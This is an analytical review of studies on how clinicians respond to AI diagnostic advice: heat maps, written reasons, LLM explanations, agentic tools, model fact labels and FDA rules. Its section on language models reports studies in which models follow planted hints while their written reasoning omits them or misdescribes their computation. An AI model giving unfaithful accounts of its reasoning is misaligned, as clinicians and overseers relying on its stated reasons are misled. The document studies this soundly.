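| Heat map | 21.6 | 48.8 |
| Similar images | 21.0 | 43.8 |
| Written reasons | 17.7 | 36.9 |

Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article from MIT's news office, reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. That is true of their first diagnosis, but they did better with the heat map when all three of their diagnoses counted. For the first diagnosis, accuracy was 8.1 points lower with written reasons than with only the prediction, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval, 20.7 points lower to 4.4 points higher). The study therefore gives no good evidence that written reasons help physicians diagnose more accurately, but it doesn't show that they do harm.

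The gains for every display also depend on how Xu and colleagues picked the photographs. The classifier's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across the conditions) was only 48% on the four main conditions, but they selected images on which it would be right about four times in five. If physicians gained in proportion to how often the AI was right, the average gain in first diagnoses would shrink from 21.5 points to about 13 if the AI were right 48% of the time.

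Physicians left much of the AI's good advice unused. The AI was right on about 80% of the images, but physicians with its help put the right diagnosis first only about 33% of the time. Even if all their correct answers were on images the AI got right, they listed its correct diagnosis first on only about four in ten of those images. They included it among their three diagnoses on up to three-quarters. Many apparently added the AI's suggestion below their own, which is a reasonable way to treat a second opinion if they still plan to test for both. As a first diagnosis, though, their own answer was usually worse than the AI's.

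### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

When the AI was wrong, no display changed physicians' accuracy by more than 2.1 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise instead of the AI's wrong suggestions. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, calls this "expertise as a firewall" in a heading.

However, if the physicians were right on 11.5% of these images by themselves, their accuracy could have fallen by at most 11.5 points. Lay people, who were right on about 70%, could have lost about 70 points. The small drop among physicians is therefore consistent with their resisting wrong advice, but also with their often following it.

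Accuracy scores also don't capture many cases in which physicians follow wrong advice. Suppose a physician looks at a photograph of lymphoma and writes "psoriasis", then changes her answer to eczema after the AI suggests it. She has accepted wrong advice, but her score stays at zero because her first answer was also wrong. To measure resistance to wrong advice, the researchers could count how often the AI's wrong diagnosis appeared in a physician's final list but not her first.

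Their own measure of deference does not solve the problem. They call participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. This label is fairly informative for lay people, since someone who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time would be wrong on both images the AI got wrong only about 9% of the time. But a physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would be wrong on both about 78% of the time, so she could count as deferential without ever having followed the AI.

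This also weakens one of the study's more worrying conclusions, that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. Deferential lay people started with lower accuracy than the others (65.8% against 72.5%). But people who are less accurate by themselves are more likely to misjudge the two images the AI got wrong, whatever it displays, so part of the difference follows from the definition of deference. A fairer test would use the human-first data to calculate each participant's relative self-reliance (how often they kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong).

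Lay people and physicians also did different tasks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of expertise. Xu and colleagues therefore gave 320 medical students the physicians' task. After they adjusted for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. This is better evidence for a protective effect of expertise, but students who knew less dermatology would be classed as deferential more often even if they followed the AI no more than physicians did.

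Columbia DBMI reports that resilience rose directly with clinical experience, but the published estimates show no steady trend. Participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were significantly less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years, but participants with five to 10 years, or with more than 20, were not. Earlier research is inconclusive. Xu and colleagues cite Tschandl's study both for the view that medical experience makes minimal difference to how well people work with AI and for the view that experts do it better.

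The difficulty of the task may explain part of the contrast. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes a study in which lay people tried to identify skin conditions from photographs. They were right 7.9% of the time after searching the web and 22.8% of the time with an AI tool. A third group used what looked like the same kind of tool, but its answers came from a panel of dermatologists. That group was right only 36.2% of the time. The panel's answers were presumably much better than that, so lay people can also leave a lot of good advice unused when the task is hard.

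### Confidence that matches accuracy

Written reasons had one apparent benefit for physicians, which was to make their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written reasons, a significant difference. When the AI was wrong, physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better with written reasons than with the other displays. For lay people, written reasons made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

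Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder about it. DHInsights interprets the result as a better sense of when to be confident and when to be cautious.

But the correlation probably doesn't show this. Its p-value of 0.010 fits about 26 data points, so each point is presumably a physician rather than a diagnosis. If so, the result means that physicians who were more accurate overall were also more confident overall. Dr Adams might be right on six images and highly confident, while Dr Brown is right on two and hesitant. Each could still be as confident in her wrong answers as in her right ones. The written reasons would then have improved calibration between physicians, but not necessarily the case-by-case calibration a physician needs when deciding whom to refer.

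### Dermatologists and reasons in their own terms

Specialists may use explanations differently from primary care physicians, who see many kinds of illness. Chanda and colleagues, in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), tested 116 clinicians on images taken with a dermatoscope, an illuminated magnifier for examining skin. The clinicians diagnosed lesions first without AI, then with the AI's predictions, and finally with both predictions and explanations.

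The explanations, which combined text and outlined regions, came from the AI's own calculation. The model looks for individual characteristics of melanoma, which it learned from the annotations of 14 dermatologists, and predicts melanoma if it finds at least two. When the screen lists two characteristics, those two led to the prediction. GPT-4V's bullet points had no such connection to the classifier.

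Chanda and colleagues report that explanations significantly raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. Xu and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy.

A later eye-tracking study with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a gain in balanced accuracy, from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). As with the fetal scans, individual responses varied widely despite the average gain. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

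This result is compatible with the weak performance of written reasons among Xu's physicians. The dermatologists were specialists judging one cancer, and they saw characteristics they already use, marked on the image. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered. Developers can choose whether an explanation comes from the model's own calculation or from a second model, so a direct comparison of the two would be useful. Text is still less common than images. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explanations for skin-cancer AI, of which 17 used images and eight used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

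### AI first or diagnosis first

According to the abstract of Xu's preprint, showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, for both lay people and physicians. The main evidence is the share of deferential participants. Among physicians who saw written reasons, this share was 19 percentage points higher in the AI-first group than in the human-first group, a difference of about four people, since the 153 physicians were spread over eight groups. After adjustment for age, experience and other characteristics, the difference fell to 12.1 points and was not significant (p = 0.150). Among lay people, the share was on average 8.4 points higher in the AI-first groups, but this difference was also not significant after adjustment.

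In both populations, final accuracy did not depend on whether participants saw the AI's prediction before or after giving their own diagnosis. Physicians who saw it from the start also ended with about a third of their leading diagnoses correct, so having to commit to an answer first does not explain why physicians left so much good advice unused.

There are still good reasons to expect order to matter. A doctor who reads "irregular border" before studying a mole will look for one, and on an ambiguous photograph she may find it. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians diagnose first to prevent this kind of anchoring. If the doctor has already written "harmless mole" when she sees the AI's answer, she has to resolve the disagreement.

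When the doctor answers before seeing the AI's answer, their agreement is also more informative. Suppose each is right on 80% of moles and their errors are unrelated. If the doctor answers first, they agree on 68% of moles and are both wrong on 4%, so about 6% of their shared answers are wrong. If she sees the AI's answer first and adopts it, they always agree, and 20% of their shared answers are wrong. In practice the benefit would be smaller because doctors and AI tend to find the same images hard, as happened with Agarwal's radiologists.

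Deciding first takes extra time, which Xu and colleagues do not estimate. In the sleep study, scorers with the opaque display took about twice as long when they had to mark the recording alone first. In primary care, the first answer might be a single typed diagnosis. If that took 20 seconds, a doctor who reviewed 30 photographs a day would spend ten extra minutes on this, with no proven gain in accuracy.

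The rule would also prevent some uses of AI. If a doctor has to diagnose every case before the tool shows her anything, it cannot save her from reading the easy ones. A sepsis alert is meant to reach clinicians before they suspect anything, so they would have no diagnosis to commit to. Busy doctors could meet the requirement by typing "rash" and moving on, which would take time without giving them an independent opinion.

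A clinic could limit the extra work by asking clinicians for a first answer only where a wrong AI prediction would be most dangerous, such as with moles that might be melanoma, and by accepting a quick choice between "harmless" and "refer". Xu and colleagues also suggest giving a brief explanation in routine cases and fuller evidence, such as similar cases or conflicting features, when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. That would save reading time, but a doctor who made the same mistake as the AI would see only the brief explanation.

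## Language models that write out their reasons

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can follow a diagnosis with several paragraphs of reasons. These put far more on the screen than a score or a heat map does, but they may not describe how the model reached the diagnosis. If they don't, clinicians learn no more about that process than they would from a label alone. The reasons may still help clinicians, because they contain medical claims that can be checked against the patient's record. Experiments so far give stronger evidence that written reasons make physicians more willing to accept correct advice than that they help physicians spot incorrect advice.

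### Why the stated reasons may not be the real ones

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each point, a neural network uses all the text so far, including the model's own output, to calculate what is likely to come next. Users can ask the model to explain its answer step by step, and researchers call the resulting steps a *chain of thought*.

The steps can influence the answer, because the network uses them to calculate the words that follow. But the steps are themselves output from the calculation and don't record how it was done. If the description of a patient has already made "pneumonia" by far the most likely answer, the network may produce steps that lead up to pneumonia. In the skin-lesion study, GPT-4V wrote reasons for another model's predictions, so its text could not describe how that model had reached them. When one model produces both the answer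 and the reasons, the reasons can describe how it reached the answer, but the user cannot tell whether they do.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation *faithful* if it correctly describes what caused the answer. Each step must matter, the answer must depend on the stated steps, and no important cause may be missing, though the explanation doesn't have to mention every calculation. The steps should also follow accepted standards of reasoning, but the paper applies this condition less strictly because an explanation can accurately describe a model's bad reasoning.

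Suppose a doctor refers a patient with the note "probable pneumonia", and a model answers "pneumonia" because of the note. Its explanation lists a fever, a cough and a cloudy patch on the X-ray. All three may be true, and they are good reasons to suspect pneumonia. The explanation is still unfaithful because it leaves out the note, which led the model to its answer. The doctor may then mistake the model's answer for a second opinion, when it only repeats her own suspicion. A doctor who had ordered antibiotics might have made the same mistake with version 1 of Epic's sepsis score.

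To test whether a model's written reasons reflect how it reached its answer, researchers add a hint to the question. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models usually chose the answer the hint suggested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Barez and colleagues also cite Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation, but its explanation described adding the digits and carrying the one.

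Zaman and Srivastava, whom Barez and colleagues cite, caution that hint tests can overstate how unfaithful explanations are, because an explanation that omits a hint may still describe the other causes of the answer correctly. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous, which is reasonable in medicine if people treat the explanation as a safeguard, as many do. Barez and colleagues' sample of 1,000 papers on chain of thought included 35 medical papers, 14 of which relied on chain of thought as an account of the model's reasoning to support a central claim. That count is approximate because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts.

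### Tests with medical exam questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. When the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it in about half of the cases, but Claude still chose the wrong option 80% of the time.

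The hint was blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions might well treat it as information from the user. Afolabi and colleagues did not test the subtler cue of a working diagnosis in a patient's notes. They also found that the newer models hardly ever showed a known weakness of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which had often chosen option B when B was the right answer in every example they saw. Some findings about unfaithful explanations therefore go out of date quickly.

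In another test, the models had to support each step of their reasoning with a quotation from the question. The researchers blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points, so the removals spoiled more answers than they corrected. Afolabi and colleagues, however, report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, and take this as likely evidence that the stated reasons were not the real ones. But they calculated the rate of improvement only on questions the model had first got wrong, which for ChatGPT was 8 of the 100.

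In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test with six models and 150 questions. They removed each clinical concept that a model had cited, and 23% of the removals changed the answer. The share was 21% when the original answer was right and 40% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that right answers can come from shortcuts that the model then covers with plausible medical language.

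A simpler explanation is that answers supported by several findings are both more likely to be right and less likely to change when one finding is removed. If a patient has crushing chest pain, a typical heart tracing and a raised blood marker of heart damage, a doctor would still diagnose a heart attack if any one of these were missing, even though all three were real reasons for the diagnosis. Wrong answers are probably also less stable, so some would have changed if the researchers had just repeated the same question. When they repeated questions ten times, about 12% of the answers differed from the model's usual one.

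Removal tests are therefore weaker evidence than the hint experiments, in which the researchers knew what had changed the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the field. It found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal computation.

A doctor on a ward can't run any of these tests, but she can check whether the patient has a fever and whether a fever suggests pneumonia. This tests the medical argument rather than the model, but a sound argument for pneumonia is a reason to treat it, whatever produced the argument. An argument can also be true but one-sided, like the reasons given for calling a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma. So whether written reasons help clinicians is a separate question from whether they are faithful.

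### Three kinds of advice from GPT-4

For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for the same 20 patients after reading a short description of each patient and looking at one or two CT or MRI images. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or to see one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, and left GPT-4's errors in the advice.

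The plainest version gave one diagnosis, with about 60 words that mostly repeated the description of the patient. The second version ranked five possible diagnoses, with a short justification for each. The third gave one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons, in about 190 words.

| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own diagnosis right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) |
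|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | 15 of 20 (75%) | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 13 of 20 (65%) listed first | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasons | 23 | 16 of 20 (80%) | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who were given step-by-step reasons were also 7.2 points more accurate than those given only the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists to recognise GPT-4's errors and override them.

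The third column suggests another explanation. Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasons changed its diagnoses as well as the display, and the new diagnoses were right more often. One more right answer in 20 can raise the accuracy of a radiologist who follows the advice by up to 5 percentage points.

### Did the reasons expose GPT-4's errors?

Step-by-step reasons did not help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses when the explanation was also wrong. In those cases, radiologists followed 30.4% of the step-by-step answers, which were about three times as long, and 30.6% of the bare ones.

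Radiologists did much worse with the ranked lists, following 80% of the wrong diagnoses at the top. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop considering others. Some of the errors in the lists may also have been easier to accept. One patient had a mass in a blind eye and many more in her liver. The step-by-step answer, melanoma that had spread from the eye, was correct. The list began with "metastatic carcinoma", which is the wrong kind of cancer but correctly implies that the cancer had spread.

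Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses regardless of the quality of the reasons. With step-by-step advice, they followed 90.8% of correct diagnoses when the explanation was correct and 94.0% when it contained an error. They may have recognised those diagnoses as correct from the images, but errors in the explanation should still have made them more hesitant if they were judging the advice by its reasons.

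The published percentages imply that nearly all of the 7.2-point advantage came from patients whom GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. Its step-by-step diagnosis was right for 16 of the 20 patients, and radiologists followed it in about 92% of those cases, which gave each of them 14.8 correct diagnoses on average. The bare diagnosis was right for 15 patients, and radiologists followed it in about 89% of those cases, for an average of 13.3. The difference of nearly one and a half patients in 20 is about 7 points. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons had better advice and accepted slightly more of it when it was right. The reasons may therefore have reduced under-reliance, but there is no sign that they reduced over-reliance.

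Spitzer and colleagues ran two analyses to separate the effect of the format from GPT-4's accuracy. In one, they kept only patients for whom GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally correct or incorrect in every format. Accuracy was then 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with ranked lists, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 77.6% without AI, and step-by-step reasons had no significant advantage. The researchers point out that this excludes patients for whom the AI made a larger difference. The sample is also very small, since the percentages fit only eight patients. With accuracy this high, GPT-4 was probably right about all eight, and if so, the analysis can't show whether reasons help people catch errors.

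The other analysis supports the researchers' view that the format itself helped, beyond any effect of better advice. It included all the patients and adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. The odds of a correct diagnosis were about 65% higher with step-by-step reasons than with the bare diagnosis (p = 0.016). For a radiologist with a 75% chance of being right, that would be an increase to about 83%. However, the estimate combines patients for whom GPT-4 was right with those for whom it was wrong, so radiologists could have improved by accepting correct advice more often, without catching any more of GPT-4's errors.

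The advantage over the bare diagnosis was no longer significant at the 5% level after a different adjustment, for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics. Each of these two groups had only 23 or 24 radiologists, so a few unusually good ones could have shifted the result. Showing each radiologist both formats would reduce that risk. To isolate the effect of the reasons, the researchers would also need to show the same diagnoses with and without them.

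### Planted errors and physicians trained to expect them

Researchers can also plant errors to test how physicians handle wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the six patients contained deliberate errors.

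Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right for 76.1% of patients, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

These averages cover all six patients, including the three whose recommendations were correct. If the errors did harm only where they appeared, the share of correct first diagnoses for the other three patients would have been about 62%. Physicians would then still have diagnosed most of those patients correctly, which would mean they did not follow the advice blindly. The comparison group had correct advice for every patient, so part of the gap may come from losing useful help rather than from being misled. Only a group without AI could have separated the two effects.

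The harm occurred even though the advice was optional and the physicians had taken the course. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The course may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy with 72 physicians trained in AI and the newer ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations again contained errors for three of six patients. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation, both based on the average of ratings from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher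 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test can help physicians decide how far to trust it overall, and the traffic light can help them decide which recommendations to doubt. Physicians saw both at once, so the result does not show which one helped. The light is more promising because it uses information from outside the model that gave the advice, whereas a model's own reasons usually support whatever it recommended.

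However, this method is probably better at catching planted errors than the errors models make themselves. Three other models have a good chance of detecting a correct answer that a researcher has altered, but if a patient is hard to diagnose, all the models may make the same mistake and the light would be green. Models that agree on a diagnosis may also give different reasons for it. In the experiment by Bolla and colleagues, pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited.

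### Agentic systems and citations

An *agentic* system uses tools while it works on a question. It may search the medical literature, run a clinical calculator or examine part of an image more closely. Some systems show each action and its result, so physicians can inspect material the model did not write, such as a published guideline.

In the preprint *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), Yan, Fang and colleagues compared OpenAI's o3 model with and without its tools. Three physicians assessed the reasoning and answers for 315 patient cases that included images. They preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 265 cases (84%). The assessment was meant to be blind, but physicians could presumably recognise the version with tools from the searches shown on screen.

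One patient was a 24-year-old woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it first made the same recommendation, then searched for whether adenosine is safe in asthma, found a guideline that warned against it, and switched to verapamil, the correct answer. A physician who doubts the change can open the guideline without needing to know why the model ran that search.

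Physicians preferred the version with tools in 265 cases. The most common source of trust was its citations of literature and guidelines (119 cases), followed by its pointing to the relevant part of an image (69), its correction of its own mistakes (66), and its use of a calculator (11).

Citations make an answer easier to verify than written reasons alone, but only if the physician checks them. She has to confirm that the source exists, supports the claim and applies to her patient. The last is the hardest to judge from a link. In 15 of the 50 cases in which physicians did not prefer the version with tools, that version had found relevant literature but misapplied it. Yan and colleagues do not report how often physicians opened a source, so the mere presence of a reference may explain some of the added trust. They also studied a general chatbot, and physicians may treat citations differently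 in a medical search tool such as OpenEvidence.

Showing more of a model's working does not always make it easier to check. The most common reason for distrust, in 21 of the 50 cases, was that the model repeated searches and criticised its own answers without making progress. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. A long record of searches that nobody has time to read could therefore have the same effect as no record.

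The physicians also ranked three answers to each case by how willing they would be to adopt them. Two came from o3, one with tools and one without, and the third came from the older GPT-4o. The researchers counted a first-place ranking as trust and any lower ranking as distrust.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that physicians ranked first (over-reliance) | 49 of about 205 (23.9%) | 67 of about 245 (27.4%) |
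| Right answers that physicians did not rank first (rejection) | 5 of about 110 (4.6%) | 37 of about 70 (52.9%) |

The percentages have different denominators, and neither measures how often a trusted answer was wrong. Physicians ranked the version with tools first in 154 cases, and its answer was wrong in 49 of them, about one in three.

"Over-reliance" is too strong for what the ranking measured, because one of the three answers had to come first even if all three were wrong and the physician would have used none of them. Random ranking would have put a third of the wrong answers first. The rejection rates have a similar problem because if both versions of o3 were right, only one could come first, and the other counted as rejected. This may explain much of the difference between 4.6% and 52.9%. A fairer test would let physicians reject all three answers and record what they would have done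 without them.

The version with tools deserved at least some of the greater trust it received, since it was right in 35% of cases, compared with about 22% without tools. Yan and colleagues chose o3 over newer OpenAI models such as GPT-5 because the newer ones hid the individual tool calls and intermediate steps from users. Physicians who move to a better model may therefore have less to inspect.

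### Would rarer errors be harder to catch?

Most of these results come from outdated models. Spitzer and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from February 2024. The most recent model in any of these experiments with physicians was ChatGPT-5.1, and in that experiment the researchers had planted the errors. The results are still evidence of how physicians respond to a convincing but wrong explanation, but not of how often they will encounter one.

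The participants saw errors very often. In the two Pakistani trials, half of the recommendations in the flawed sets were wrong, as were 20% to 35% of GPT-4's leading diagnoses for the radiologists and about 65% of the answers from o3 with tools. By contrast, Afolabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 answered 92% of their exam questions correctly without a hint. Diagnosing real patients is harder than answering exam questions, but a physician who uses a current model could easily see many right answers in a row before a wrong one.

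If a language model's reasons are usually right, the wrong ones might be harder to catch. Checking a paragraph of reasons takes time, and after 50 checks that found nothing, a busy physician has little incentive to make another. As with scans, the remaining errors would tend to be on the hard cases, and the reasons might be mostly true. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* and similar reviews can't settle this, because their evidence comes largely from older kinds of tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, confident text makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

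Even so, a more accurate model could reduce the total harm. Suppose a model is wrong about 20 patients in 100 and physicians follow 30% of its wrong answers, roughly as the radiologists did with step-by-step advice. Six patients would get a wrong diagnosis from the AI. If a better model were wrong about only 5 in 100, at most five would, even if physicians followed every wrong answer. But a hospital that assumed physicians would still follow only 30% of wrong answers would predict one or two, which could be too low.

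Written cases may also miss some ways that early advice affects a diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of language models have used fixed descriptions of patients or structured tasks. In a consultation, the model's suggestion can appear while the physician is still asking questions. A persuasive but wrong explanation could then influence her questions, so that the finding that would have contradicted it is missing from the record she later uses to check it.

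None of the experiments described here varied how often the AI was wrong while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do so by planting the same error after 4 correct recommendations for some physicians and after 40 for others, then comparing how many in each group noticed it. Such a trial would take a lot of physicians' time, because each physician in the second group would have to work through 41 patients to provide one observation about a wrong answer.

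## Labels and laws on what clinicians must be told about a model

Developers can also give clinicians facts about a model that are the same for every patient, such as how often it was wrong in tests. Rules in the United States and the European Union require developers to disclose some of these facts, although American regulators have just removed one of the main requirements.

A hypothetical tool helps show what such rules achieve. It checks chest X-rays for lung cancer and displays only "suspicious" or "not suspicious". Of every 1,000 patients at the hospital that uses it, 10 have cancer. The tool flags 9 of them, along with 99 of the 990 patients without cancer. Only one "suspicious" result in twelve is therefore correct, but clinicians could not tell that from the screen.

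### The Model Facts label

The idea of a label for clinicians came from a planning meeting at Duke. A team had built a model that predicts, at admission, whether a patient will die in hospital, so that staff could discuss goals of care early with high-risk patients. Someone asked whether the model could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes the one-page fact sheet that the Duke team wrote for its model. The sheet warns against using the model to prioritise patients for intensive care. This would be dangerous because the model learned from patients who received treatment. An earlier model for pneumonia, for example, rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. They did die less often, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used those ratings to allocate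 beds might have withheld the treatment that kept them alive.

*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a standard version, the "Model Facts" label. It is meant to fit on one page and tell clinicians when and how to use a model's output, and when and how not to. The right-hand column below shows the label filled in for the invented X-ray tool.

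| Field | Purpose | Possible entry for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, locale and version | Identifies the model and the site | Chest X-ray tool, version 2, this hospital |
| Summary | Outlines what the model does | Looks for signs of lung cancer in adults |
| Mechanism of risk score calculation | Explains how inputs become an output | A neural network scores one X-ray; scores above 0.4 appear as "suspicious" |
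| Validation and performance | Gives test results, with links to studies | Flags 9 in 10 cancers; 1 flag in 12 is right |
| Uses and directions | Defines the intended patients and decisions | Second check after a radiologist's own reading |
| Warnings | Lists uses to avoid | Not tested on patients who have had lung surgery |
| Other information | Links to further details | Published studies |

Sendak and colleagues give an example label for a sepsis model. It includes warnings against using the model in settings where nobody has evaluated it, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or to assign treatment automatically.

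Each hospital needs its own label with local results. For Epic's sepsis model, the label would also have to give the hospital's alert threshold. Sendak and colleagues argue that AUROC gives no practical guidance to a clinician who has just received an alert, although their example label includes it.

The label was presented as a starting point that needed rigorous testing before anyone adopted it. Duke nevertheless creates one for each of its machine learning projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*. Another format is the *model card*, a one- or two-page record that Google introduced mainly for communication between developers. The name has since spread to health care, where US regulators used it for the facts they required about predictive tools.

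### Whether clinicians find, understand and use them

In 2024, *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* showed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts three documents describing the same model. The documents were a Model Facts label, a model card, and one that followed TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models in scientific papers.

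Participants liked the first page of the Model Facts label best and the model card least. But the label left out information they considered essential, including how many patients were in the training data and which patients the developers had excluded. The TRIPOD-AI document had this information and felt familiar because it resembled a journal article, though some clinicians found parts of it too technical or said they might as well read the whole paper.

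Even people who knew the terms had trouble judging performance figures. One clinician could work out what such a figure meant each time but could not immediately tell whether it was good. The clinicians preferred sensitivity, specificity and counts of false alarms, and they wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on. That depends on the decision, since one correct flag in twelve may justify a second look at an X-ray but not surgery.

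The AI experts thought developers often wrote the warnings too vaguely. A developer without clinical training may not know which misuse is likely. The paper cites a case in which researchers used a breast cancer tool to guide patients' initial treatment, although its developers had designed it to estimate the risk of recurrence after treatment. The tool's recommendations for initial treatment were inadequate. A specific warning might have prevented this misuse if the researchers had read it.

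It is doubtful that many clinicians would read about a model. Those in the study said that they or their colleagues lacked the time, and that people would probably ignore or forget disclaimers. They suggested a short summary inside the clinical software, with more detail on request. The researchers had invited 26 clinicians, but 18 did not take part, eight of them for lack of time, so those who did were probably more interested in the subject than most.

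The interviews also took place under favourable conditions, because the researchers handed participants the documents and asked for their opinions. They did not test whether clinicians would look for a label during a shift, or whether reading one would change a decision. The paper cites an earlier study by Frey and colleagues, in which participants did not understand the Model Facts label or its table of results.

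### What a label can add about one patient

Suppose the X-ray tool marks a patient, Mr Novak, as "suspicious". His doctor might assume he probably has cancer. If she has read the label, she knows only about one in twelve flagged patients does, which might stop her from alarming him unnecessarily. But the figure is the same for all 108 flagged patients, so it can't help her tell whether he is one of the nine with cancer.

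A label is more informative about a patient who differs from those in the tests. If Mr Novak has had part of a lung removed, the warning about lung surgery gives the doctor a reason to doubt his result, but she has to remember it at the right moment. Some of the Dutch study's AI experts wanted the software to block predictions for patients outside a model's intended group. Clinicians disagreed about this. One pointed out that some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests and thought the clinician should decide. Others worried that pop-up warnings would add to alert fatigue.

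To distinguish between flagged patients, the screen has to show something that varies between them. The X-ray tool already calculates a score, but reduces it to one of two results, flagged or not flagged. Suppose that 18 of the 108 flagged patients have high scores and 6 of these have cancer, while the other 90 score just above the threshold and 3 of them have cancer. If the screen showed which group Mr Novak was in, his doctor would know whether his chance of cancer was about one in three or one in thirty. The doctor can't learn this from the model's label, which is written before the patient arrives.

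### The American test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much diagnostic software. Congress exempted some decision support in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exemption. To qualify, software has to meet all four conditions in the statute:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
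2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them when she makes a decision about a patient.

For the fourth condition, the FDA has recommended that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in tests. It has also recommended telling the user about problems with the individual patient's data, such as missing values. A Model Facts label does not contain information about individual cases.

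The invented X-ray tool fails the first condition because it analyses medical images. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the statutory wording, which excludes such software. Adding a heat map or written reasons would not make the tool qualify. A program that compared a radiologist's written findings with a guideline might qualify, since it would not analyse the image itself.

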